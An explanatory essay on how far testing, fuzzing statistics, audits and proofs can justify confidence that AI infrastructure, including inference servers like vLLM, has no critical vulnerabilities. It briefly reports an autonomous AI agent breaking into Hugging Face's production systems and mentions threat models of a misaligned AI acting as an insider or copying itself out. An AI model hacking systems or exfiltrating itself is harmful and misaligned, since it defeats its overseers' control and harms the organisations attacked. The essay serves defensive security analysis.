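# How to Become Extremely Confident That AI Infrastructure Has No Critical Vulnerabilities

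## AI infrastructure, its attackers and the claim to be justified

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software on which organisations train, store and run AI models. It includes chips and their firmware, operating systems, networks, the schedulers that assign work, and the serving programs that answer users. Much of it is ordinary data-centre equipment that runs large programs. Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider in. The contents are less ordinary because they include model weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who reaches the files can copy them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, points out that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's design and some fairly cheap computing power to run the model without restriction or monitoring.

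Security teams usually settle for making break-ins difficult and detecting them quickly. A more demanding goal is to know that the critical parts of AI infrastructure contain no flaw that would let an attacker take control. Whether anyone can know this depends on what those parts are, who is attacking, and what "no flaw" means.

### The layers, from the chip upward

The lowest layer is the AI accelerator, a processor built for the matrix calculations that make up most of a model's work. Weights can stay encrypted on disk and in transit, but the accelerator normally computes on them unencrypted. An attacker who reads its memory gets the weights and whatever users have typed, and one who can alter its calculations can sabotage a training run without changing any files. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore ask, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for tamper protection around the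 cores and memory where data is unencrypted.

Firmware is the built-in program that starts a device and manages it. It runs before the operating system, so an attacker who replaces it can keep control of the device even after the owner reinstalls the operating system and all the software that runs on it. The attacker can also make the device misreport its own state.

Accelerators sit in groups inside a host, a more conventional computer with its own processor and operating system. The core of the operating system, the kernel, controls memory and devices for every program on the machine, so an attacker who controls the kernel can read those programs' data. The operating system passes work to the accelerator through software called a driver. Drivers commonly run with the kernel's privileges, so a flaw in one can let an ordinary job take control of the host. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators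 that keep a model safe even if the host is compromised, and they find that current products don't yet do this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking still depend on a protected region of the host's processor.

Large models run across many accelerators at once, and an attacker who taps an unencrypted link between them can read the data in transit. The scheduler decides which job runs on which machine, so it needs authority over all of them. An attacker who takes over the scheduler gains that authority and can start a job on a machine that holds the weights, or collect the passwords and keys that other jobs carry.

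The top layer is the inference server, the program that accepts requests, passes them to the model and returns the answers. It receives data from strangers all day and can access the model's weights. An attacker who controls it gets the weights, other people's conversations and a foothold for attacking the layers below. The attack can also spread to other machines. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes a flaw in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. An attacker who controlled the primary machine of a vLLM deployment could use it to take over the rest.

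Every layer has suppliers too. An attacker who alters a chip or a software library before delivery has no need to break in later.

### The basic terms

Suppose a data centre keeps its weights behind a small program called the gatekeeper. When a request arrives, the gatekeeper looks up the name on it in a list of approved people and sends the weights only if it finds the name there.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. The gatekeeper's specification might be that, for every possible request, the program sends no weight data if the name is not on the list. Suppose the programmer set aside room for 64 characters and forgot to check the name's length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program keeps its yes-or-no decision. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the system is meant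 to enforce. An input or program that takes advantage of it is an exploit. A mistake that only made the gatekeeper slow would be a bug, but not a vulnerability unless a security rule depended on speed.

The gatekeeper's flaw is also a critical vulnerability, meaning that it gives an attacker control of the system or its most valuable data, either by itself or in a short chain with other flaws. Practitioners often use a numerical cut-off instead, and count a flaw as critical if the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates its severity at 9 or above on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND counted almost 30,000 such flaws reported in the decade before its study.

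The trusted computing base is every component that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Here it includes the gatekeeper, the compiler that translated it into machine instructions, the approved list, the operating system and the chip. A program that draws usage charts on the same machine is outside the base, provided the operating system prevents it from accessing the gatekeeper's memory.

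The gatekeeper's specification refers to names but does not require the program to check who is using them. A thief who types an approved person's name receives the weights, and the program still meets its specification.

### The attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It then defined five cumulative security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should withstand.

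| Level | Attacks that a system at this level should thwart | Independent security layers required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted mass attacks | None stated |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | None stated |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year | 4 |
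| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 8 |

The right-hand column reflects RAND's assumption that some barriers will fail, because strong attackers hold stocks of zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker. RAND therefore puts other barriers behind them. Its wording is also more cautious at the highest level. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its own. A proof or near-certainty that a barrier has no flaw would be a different kind of protection, stronger at that barrier but useless against bribery. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to research know-how, some of which can leave a company in a brief conversation, however good its software is.

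Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on it with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can draw on state infrastructure and on access the state has built up over decades. They may use insiders, tampered supplies, physical intrusion, network attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through a system's timing, power use or other physical behaviour. They want research software as well as weights, and they may want to corrupt or disable a system instead of stealing from it.

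The standard is a first draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that draws on security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware purchases and staff vetting. These are meant to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could activate it within six months of choosing to. The draft mainly considers a company close to automating its own AI research. It also treats a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions.

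Nobody claims to have reached SL5 yet. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving it was "currently not possible". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, best practice at frontier AI companies still falls short of SL5, and automated AI research will probably arrive before they reach it. Experts also disagree about how much security would be enough. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Public evidence cannot easily settle this, because most of the state attacks that RAND's national security interviewees knew about never became public.

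### One flaw from 2026

CVE-2026-22778, a vulnerability in vLLM that became public on 2 February 2026, shows how far this attacker is from everyday practice. The project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), describes a chain of two weaknesses. The first was an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers cannot predict where it is. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, the leaked address reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The second weakness was an overflow in an image decoder, the same kind of flaw as the gatekeeper's over-long name. Together they let an outsider run any command on the server.

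A default installation required no login, and requiring a key did not prevent the attack, because an attacker could reach the vulnerable code before the server checked the key. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, with attack difficulty rated low, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists the outcome as "full compromise of the affected system". It affected every version from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but only on servers that ran a video model.

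The overflow was in a third-party media library, which vLLM's developers had not written but which was part of their trusted computing base. A leaked address alone gives an attacker no control, and an overflow is much harder to exploit when the attacker has to guess among billions of addresses, so a reviewer who graded the two weaknesses separately could have passed over both. We cannot tell from this single case how common such flaws are.

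The attacker can also be an AI system. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to its own models, whose hacking ability it had been evaluating.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who call a system secure may mean any of three things. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *A* be the set of everything the attacker can do, *M* a model of how the machine behaves, and *S* the specification. The general form of a security claim is then:

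for every action *a* in *A*, the system running on *M* never violates *S*.

"No flaw is known" is a much weaker claim than "no critical vulnerability exists". It covers only the actions that somebody has tried or thought through, and only the results that they have shared. It can become false within hours even if nobody has changed the system. It also gives little assurance against an attacker who collects zero-days.

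The claim "No flaw of this kind exists" has the full form, with an *S* that covers one kind of failure. For the gatekeeper, *S* might be that the program never writes outside the memory set aside for it. If the claim is true, no name, however long, will cause an overflow, even one that no tester will ever try. The thief with the borrowed name still gets through, because this *S* does not cover him.

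Justifying the claim "no flaw exists" would require an *S* that covers everything the owner would regard as a breach, an *A* that covers everything any attacker could ever do, and an *M* identical to the physical machine. No such lists exist. RAND's researchers assumed that some attack methods were still unknown to security experts, which implies that their own *A* was incomplete.

Even a flawless argument for the middle claim therefore leaves *A* and *M* open to question. The gatekeeper may be safe from an attacker who can only send requests, but not from one with a probe on the memory chip. It may also be safe on a model in which memory keeps its contents until a program changes them, but physical interference can change a bit in a real memory chip. Configuration belongs in the model too, because the same release of vLLM was exposed to CVE-2026-22778 only when a video model was loaded.

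The claim worth trying to justify is a broad version of the middle one. For a named system, in a stated version and configuration, no sequence of actions open to an attacker of SL5 strength gives that attacker control of the system or its most valuable data. Anyone who claims this has to state which actions and which machine model the evidence covers, and how likely these are to match the real attacker and the real machine. Because that likelihood is a matter of degree, so is being "extremely confident" in the claim.

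### How experts rank the options

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda from the security company Irregular, RAND and others, reports what specialists thought the field should do first. Fourteen workshop participants scored the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts estimated the effort. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first in importance. Confidential computing, which runs programs inside a region of a chip that the rest of the machine cannot read, ranked fourth. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, ranked ninth.

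The order among the three technical options means little. Their average scores were 42.7, 36.8 and 35.2 on a scale from −10 to 100, with standard deviations of about 43 to 45. With at most fourteen raters, the standard error of each average is around 12 points, which is more than the gap between fourth and ninth place.

Their cost-effectiveness scores differed far more, at 1.74 for auditing, 0.03 for formal verification and 0.02 for confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues calculated these scores by dividing importance by the product of effort and the number of existing projects plus one. Since auditing and verification scored almost the same on importance, the roughly sixtyfold difference between them comes from the estimates of effort and the number of existing projects. The scores do not measure how much assurance a dollar buys. The item that participants scored under verification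 was also narrower than its title. It covered provably preventing an unaligned AI from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out. Participants were not asked to score proofs about operating systems or chips in general as a separate item.

Some of the authors disclose that they stand to gain from the agenda. Two co-founded and hold equity in Irregular, which sells red-teaming (simulated attacks on a client's systems), assessment and auditing. Another co-founded Watertight AI, whose monitoring tools for AI agents fit the recommendations on agents and on formal verification. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias. But Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, which is a reason to treat auditing's high cost-effectiveness score with some caution.

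The candidate methods for justifying the claim address different parts of it. Testing and search try as many of the attacker's actions as time allows, and AI auditing extends the search to far more code than human reviewers could read. Machine-checked proof covers every action in *A*, but only for the specification someone has written. AI may now be making such proofs practical for large programs. Engineers can also shrink the trusted computing base so that there is less to test, audit or prove. Inspecting the chips and the running machine helps find where the hardware in the building differs from *M*. These methods don't cover the people and AI agents with legitimate access, who may not need a vulnerability, so the owner needs separate grounds for trusting them.

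## What testing can show about flaws nobody has found

A single failed test shows that a flaw exists. A long run of tests without a failure can't rule out a flaw, but it does make a high failure rate implausible, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication could still have a true complication rate of 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advise doctors to divide three by the number of operations to get the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the risk.

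The same rule applies to software. Suppose that a program fails on each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than one campaign in twenty would finish without a failure.

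Testers can count hours of operation instead of trials. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per 10⁹ hours on average, they need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need about 34 years.

Even at the target failure rate, a company with 100,000 servers would have a failure about every 14 months. Those servers would accumulate the required hours in three and a half years if they all ran the same software throughout. But companies update their software much more often than that, and each update creates a program with a new unknown *p*.

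### Two arguments from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined whether testing could ever establish the reliability that aircraft and nuclear reactors need. A system with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, their example, would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

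They also looked for ways around the problem. Engineers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to show up. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

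Alternatively, separate teams could write the same program, and the system could use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict.

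The exception is a system that rarely receives an input in use but that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of a million. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. A server's start-up code is closer to this case, although an attacker may be able to run it more often than its owner does.

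The calculation assumes that each input has the same chance of causing a failure and that test conditions match real use. If the chance of failure varied over time, testing would be even harder, because testers would have to measure how it changes. Testers must also be able to tell wrong answers from right ones, which can take longer than running the test.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but they started from what the tester believes beforehand. If the tester has almost no opinion about the failure rate and the system then runs for *T* hours without failing, Bayes' rule gives a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. After a year without failure, the chance of a second failure-free year is therefore only one half.

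Earlier evidence, such as a good record for similar systems, works like extra hours of testing. A tester who can test for a thousand hours, but wants an even chance that the next million will pass without a failure, needs earlier evidence equivalent to the other 999,000, so most of the confidence comes from that evidence. Like the NASA argument, this one assumes a constant failure rate and realistic conditions. It also assumes a mathematical form for the tester's prior belief that gives no weight to the possibility that the program has no flaws. Giving that possibility some weight, called the *probability of perfection*, changes the calculation considerably.

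Very reliable programs could still exist even if both arguments are right. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood says only that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

### Fuzzing as a survey of species

Testers can send inputs to most data-centre software much faster than its users do. Fuzzing uses this speed to run a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs while a monitor checks for failures, such as writes outside the permitted memory. A fuzzer that sent the gatekeeper names of random length would trigger the 64-character overflow almost at once. *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (Böhme, Bodden and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which fuzzes open-source software, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects by 2024.

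Fuzzers differ in how much information they use about the program's internals. A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without using any. A greybox fuzzer, the most common type, records which code each input reaches, then keeps and varies the inputs that reach new code. A whitebox fuzzer calculates which input would make the program follow a chosen path through its code.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology to interpret a testing campaign that finds no vulnerability. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss some rare species, but the catch gives some indication of how many. If many species were caught only once, the ecologist probably missed many others. In software testing, each test input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to the insect's species.

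The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses their work on the German navy's Enigma cipher as its example. If *n* inputs have been run and *f*₁ paths have been seen exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about *f*₁/*n*. This is because an input picked at random from the record and moved to the end would have a new path only if no other input had taken it, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs.

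Böhme ran the greybox fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The vLLM overflow was also in image decoding. The table shows two points in the fuzzing campaign, and its last row applies the rule of three to the same data.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
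| Good-Turing estimate: chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Rule of three: highest plausible chance that the next input causes a crash | 0.05 in a million | 0.02 in a million |

After a day, the fuzzer needed about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes, to find one more path. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input takes a new path. Böhme also uses it as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, because an input that first reveals one would count as taking a new path. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a limit about 30 times lower. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful as a measure of how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has not yet exercised.

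When the inputs are a random sample, the estimate is accurate but slightly high. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tests the estimate on artificial data with a known answer. With a sample of 25, the estimated chance of seeing something new averaged 0.293, and the true chance was 0.277.

### Fuzzers that learn as they go

A greybox fuzzer uses each discovery to choose what to try next, so its inputs are not a random sample. In 2018 Böhme found that the ecologists' estimates still worked reasonably well for AFL. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz reported that estimates designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk. The fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a given error as it learns, but the estimate still counts all the inputs from its earlier, less effective search. An engineer who stopped when the estimate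 fell to an agreed limit might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that limit.

One of the corrections they proposed makes a separate estimate for each seed, a stored input that the fuzzer varies, and then averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) compared this correction with another, called Reset, on widely used programs. Reset's estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program, while the seed-by-seed average was typically about 70 times too high. The seed-by-seed average is the safer choice because an overestimate only wastes computing time, while an underestimate can lead a company to stop looking too early.

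Lee and Böhme also addressed a problem with counting pieces of code instead of whole paths, which is that one unusual input can reach a thousand new pieces at once. In their example, the hundredth input does this, and the Good-Turing estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or about 10, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached a piece of code no other input reached. The example has three such inputs, so the estimate is 3/100.

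For blackbox fuzzing, this change cut the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. It also improved the seed-by-seed average for greybox fuzzing, but the result was still about 30 times too high. On four programs with bugs that a blackbox fuzzer could find within a day, the new estimate overstated the chance of finding a bug by roughly 40 to 350 times. Most new code contains no bug, so any estimate based on new code will overstate the risk.

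Estimates of how much remains to be found are even less reliable. A common formula estimates the number of undiscovered paths as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. For libjpeg-turbo, the estimate after 12 hours was about 1,400. AFL found only about 450 more paths over the rest of the week, and by then the formula's estimate had fallen to 16. In other evaluations, such estimates have tended to be too low. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) have planned experiments, described in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, to test whether the fuzzer's learning from coverage feedback causes these errors. They will also test a proposal that the estimates become reliable once *f*₁ has fallen to *f*₂.

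### Counting flaws with two audit teams

Code auditors produce a list of flaws rather than a series of random trials, so they need a different way to estimate how many flaws they missed. Biologists estimate a fish population by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Researchers first applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspection in 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

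Suppose two teams independently audit the same inference server. Team A reports 30 flaws, team B reports 24, and 18 appear on both lists. Team B therefore found 18 of A's 30 flaws, or 60%. If B was equally likely to find any flaw, its 24 are about 60% of the total, so the server has about 40. The teams found 36 different flaws between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

In general, the estimate is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of items on both. Chapman's version, which corrects for small counts, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. Here it gives 39.8.

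The weak step is assuming that B is equally good at finding every flaw. Suppose the server has 100 flaws, and 60 of them are so subtle that neither team can find them. Their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 40, but the teams would have missed 64 flaws instead of four. Even if each team found three of the subtle flaws, with none in common, the estimate would rise only to 33 × 27/18, or 49.5. The estimate stays low because both teams find many of the same easy flaws, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is large.

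Teams with the same tools or training make this worse, because they are likely to overlook the same things. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which reviews the method, points out that the total depends on an assumption that no one can test from the lists alone.

The estimate can also be too high. If two teams describe the same flaw differently and nobody notices the match, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The same happens if the teams divide the code between them. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, a study of real requirements documents, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

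*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for a suitable estimate, so two teams give only a rough guide. The method is also hard to check in the field. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions in their early study, but nobody knew the true number of defects.

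### An attacker who chooses the input

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both treat inputs as random draws from a fixed distribution, but an attacker picks the one input that works. Suppose the gatekeeper's programmer left in a test password, an eight-byte value that makes the program send the weights to anyone who enters it. A random eight-byte input has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching it, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

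According to Böhme, OSS-Fuzz was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day in 2018 for just over 50 projects, or about 200 billion per project. At that rate, a blackbox fuzzer would take around 250,000 years, on average, to guess the password. After one day without a failure, a tester could correctly use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 1.5 in 100 billion inputs, but an attacker who read the password in the source code would still get in on the first attempt.

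A whitebox fuzzer could also work out the eight bytes, but it would do so by analysing the code. Its inputs are therefore not a random sample, and neither estimate applies to them.

The rule of three therefore puts no limit on an attacker's chance of success. It still applies to failures that nobody provokes, such as crashes in ordinary use, and to attacks that depend on a random choice the defender keeps secret. For example, if a tester repeats one attack, with memory addresses randomised afresh each time, and it never works, the rule limits the chance that it will work next time. That limit holds only while the addresses stay secret, and in the vLLM flaw an error message revealed most of that secret.

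The Good-Turing estimate describes the fuzzer's own search, and Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. The estimate therefore applies, at best, to an attacker who runs the same fuzzer from the same starting files. Even against that attacker, it gives little assurance. After 24 hours of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the attacker could try about 13,000 more inputs before the chance of reaching a new path passed 1%, and AFL ran that many in nine seconds. Most new paths are harmless, but the estimate does not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

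Exhaustive testing avoids the objection because it leaves the attacker no untested input to choose. At that campaign's speed of about 1,400 inputs a second, a tester could try every four-byte input to a function in 35 days, but trying every eight-byte input would take some 400 million years. If the function's behaviour depends on anything besides its input, the tester also has to repeat the work for every state the program can be in.

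Capture-recapture counts flaws, so it assumes nothing about how an attacker chooses inputs. But the attacker is in effect a third team, with different methods and a reason to look where the auditors did not. Böhme argues in *Guarantees in Security* (2024) that every way of checking software has blind spots and that attackers routinely exploit them. He cites that year's Pwn2Own hacking contest, where one person, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge.

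The owner has good reason to doubt the system if two competent teams searched the same code, a careful comparison of their lists shows little overlap, and the estimate is that many flaws remain. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because it covers only the kinds of flaw those teams could find.

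## Auditing effort against complexity

An owner can use two audits of the same code to estimate how many flaws remain, but also needs to know how much more auditing it would take for an attacker to find nothing. That depends on how long the attacker searches, how many flaws the system has, and how much harder some flaws are to find than others.

### A million equally obscure flaws

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* describes a hypothetical product with a million flaws that is the size of Windows 2000, or about 35 million lines of code. A tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find any particular flaw. A part-time attacker searches for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of specialists and help from allied governments, which together provide 10 million hours of testing a year.

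The chance of finding a particular flaw in *h* hours is 1 − e^(−*h*/10⁹), or roughly *h*/10⁹ when *h* is small. In one year the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any given flaw, and since there are a million flaws, he can expect to find one. The defender finds about 1% of them, or 10,000. There is therefore only a 1% chance that the defender has found the attacker's flaw, so the defender's work hardly hinders him. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 flaws and 10%, but his own inputs lead to the lower figures.) Even if only one flaw in a hundred matters for security, 100 such attackers can expect to find one that does in a year, with a hundredth of the defender's hours.

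Now suppose both sides can search a thousand times as much. The defender's 10 billion hours are ten times the average needed to find each flaw, so each flaw escapes with probability e^(−10), and about 45 of the million remain. The attacker's million hours give him a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each of those, so he would find 0.045 flaws on average. Machines that speed up everyone's search equally would therefore help the defender greatly.

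Complexity has little effect on auditing effort in this example. If the product had ten million flaws, the defender would need 12.3 billion hours instead of 10 billion to reduce them to the same 45.

### Flaws of very different difficulty

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find. Fuzzing, for example, finds the gatekeeper's overflow far more easily than its test password. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) compared a theory of software testing with failure data that Adams had collected at IBM. The less obvious flaws were spread roughly evenly in difficulty on a logarithmic scale. In a system like that, about as many flaws take between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to find as take between 10,000 and 100,000.

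Let *c* be the number of flaws in each such band, with bands that span a factor of e (about 2.7) instead of ten. A flaw that takes 1/*ε* hours to find, on average, has a discovery rate of *ε* per hour, and the number of flaws with rates between *ε* and *ε* + d*ε* is (*c*/*ε*) d*ε*. After the defender has searched for *t* hours and fixed everything found, a flaw with rate *ε* is still there with probability e^(−*εt*). An attacker with *a* hours finds a surviving flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*εa*). Adding up over all rates gives the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find:

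∫ (*c*/*ε*) e^(−*εt*) (1 − e^(−*εa*)) d*ε* = *c* ln(1 + *a*/*t*)

The same result follows from the rate at which the defender finds flaws. After *t* hours, the defender finds *c*/*t* flaws an hour. Anderson derives this slow improvement for large systems in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). An attacker who searches the same way finds what the defender would have found in another *a* hours, and adding up *c*/*t* over those hours gives *c* ln(1 + *a*/*t*).

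| Defender's hours for each hour of the attacker's | Flaws the attacker expects to find, *c* = 1 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

If the attacker's finds are independent, the chance that he finds nothing is (*t*/(*t* + *a*))^*c*. For *c* = 1 this is Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which gives even odds of a second clean year when *a* = *t*. For *c* = 10, with *a* still equal to *t*, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

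To keep the attacker's expected finds below a small number *δ*, the defender needs about *ca*/*δ* hours, where *c* stands for complexity and *a* for the attacker's effort. Brady and colleagues argue that *c* is proportional to the size of the space under test if the quality of the code is uniform. Twice as much code would then need twice as much searching to reach the same level of assurance. It could need more if the new parts interact with the old ones in ways that nobody tests.

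An attacker whose 1,000 people each search for 2,000 hours spends 2 million hours, which is one year's work for the SL5 operation. If *c* is 10 and the owner will accept one expected find per hundred such attacks, the defender needs 2 billion hours. Human auditors would take a million working years. A million AI agents, each as good as one of the attacker's people, would finish in 12 weeks, or in eight days if *c* were 1. But if AI also makes the attacker's people a thousand times faster, the defender needs a thousand times as many hours. Only the ratio *a*/*t* matters, so a speed-up that both sides share does not change the expected number of finds. Anderson reached the same conclusion about open-source code, arguing that anything that makes flaws easier to find helps attack and defence equally.

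An owner can estimate *c* from the audit itself. If doubling the total hours reveals seven more flaws, *c* is about 7/ln 2, or 10. If a tenfold increase reveals none, then by the rule of three, *c* is below 3/ln 10, or 1.3, with 95% confidence. In that case, an attacker with a hundredth of the defender's total hours could expect to find at most 0.013 flaws.

These figures hold only under several assumptions:

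- The even spread continues among flaws harder than any found so far. If such flaws are scarcer, the formula overstates the danger.
- A flaw that is hard for the defender to find is equally hard for the attacker.
- The defender searches the whole system. Code that nobody has searched has a *t* of zero, and the formula puts no limit on what an attacker might find there.
- The owner fixes each flaw at once and adds no new ones.
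- The system has enough flaws for averages to mean something. A small program might have none at all, and the formula makes no allowance for that.

### What fuzzers find with more machines

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of flaws found grows with effort. They ran two popular greybox fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would have found, they divided the recorded times by the number of machines, so a flaw that took one machine 64 minutes counts as taking 64 machines one minute. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly, so the real effort would be higher.

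One set of tests used 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of vulnerabilities found in a fixed time, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 97% or more of the variation. The formula predicts this pattern, because doubling the effort always finds *c* ln 2 more flaws. But extra machines find the same flaws much faster. With 512 machines, the fuzzer needed less than a minute to find what one machine had found in five hours and 40 minutes.

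Böhme and Falk illustrate their result with a story about Google. Its fuzzers have stopped finding bugs, so it runs them on 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines as Google's new total has about a 15% chance or less of finding another bug. That seems too low. A doubling is 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it should yield 15% of five bugs, or 0.75 bugs on average, rather than a 15% chance of one bug. The attacker also starts afresh instead of continuing Google's search, so the formula gives about 1.2 bugs.

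Some of the programs gave diminishing returns even on the logarithmic scale. In AFL's 45-minute runs on Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the program than eight did. Such a plateau does not prove that little is left to find. On libxml2, a library that reads structured documents, coverage suddenly rose again after levelling off. When Böhme and Falk extended those campaigns to three months, they saw two separate phases of steady growth, so an auditor who had stopped during the first would have underestimated what remained.

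### Whether the pool runs dry

Evidence about long periods comes from public vulnerability reports, because nobody runs the same fuzzer for decades. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a US government index of these reports from May 2003 to test whether years of finding and fixing flaws had slowed the discovery of new ones. He followed four operating systems from their release, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 reported flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None showed a statistically significant decline in the rate of reports.

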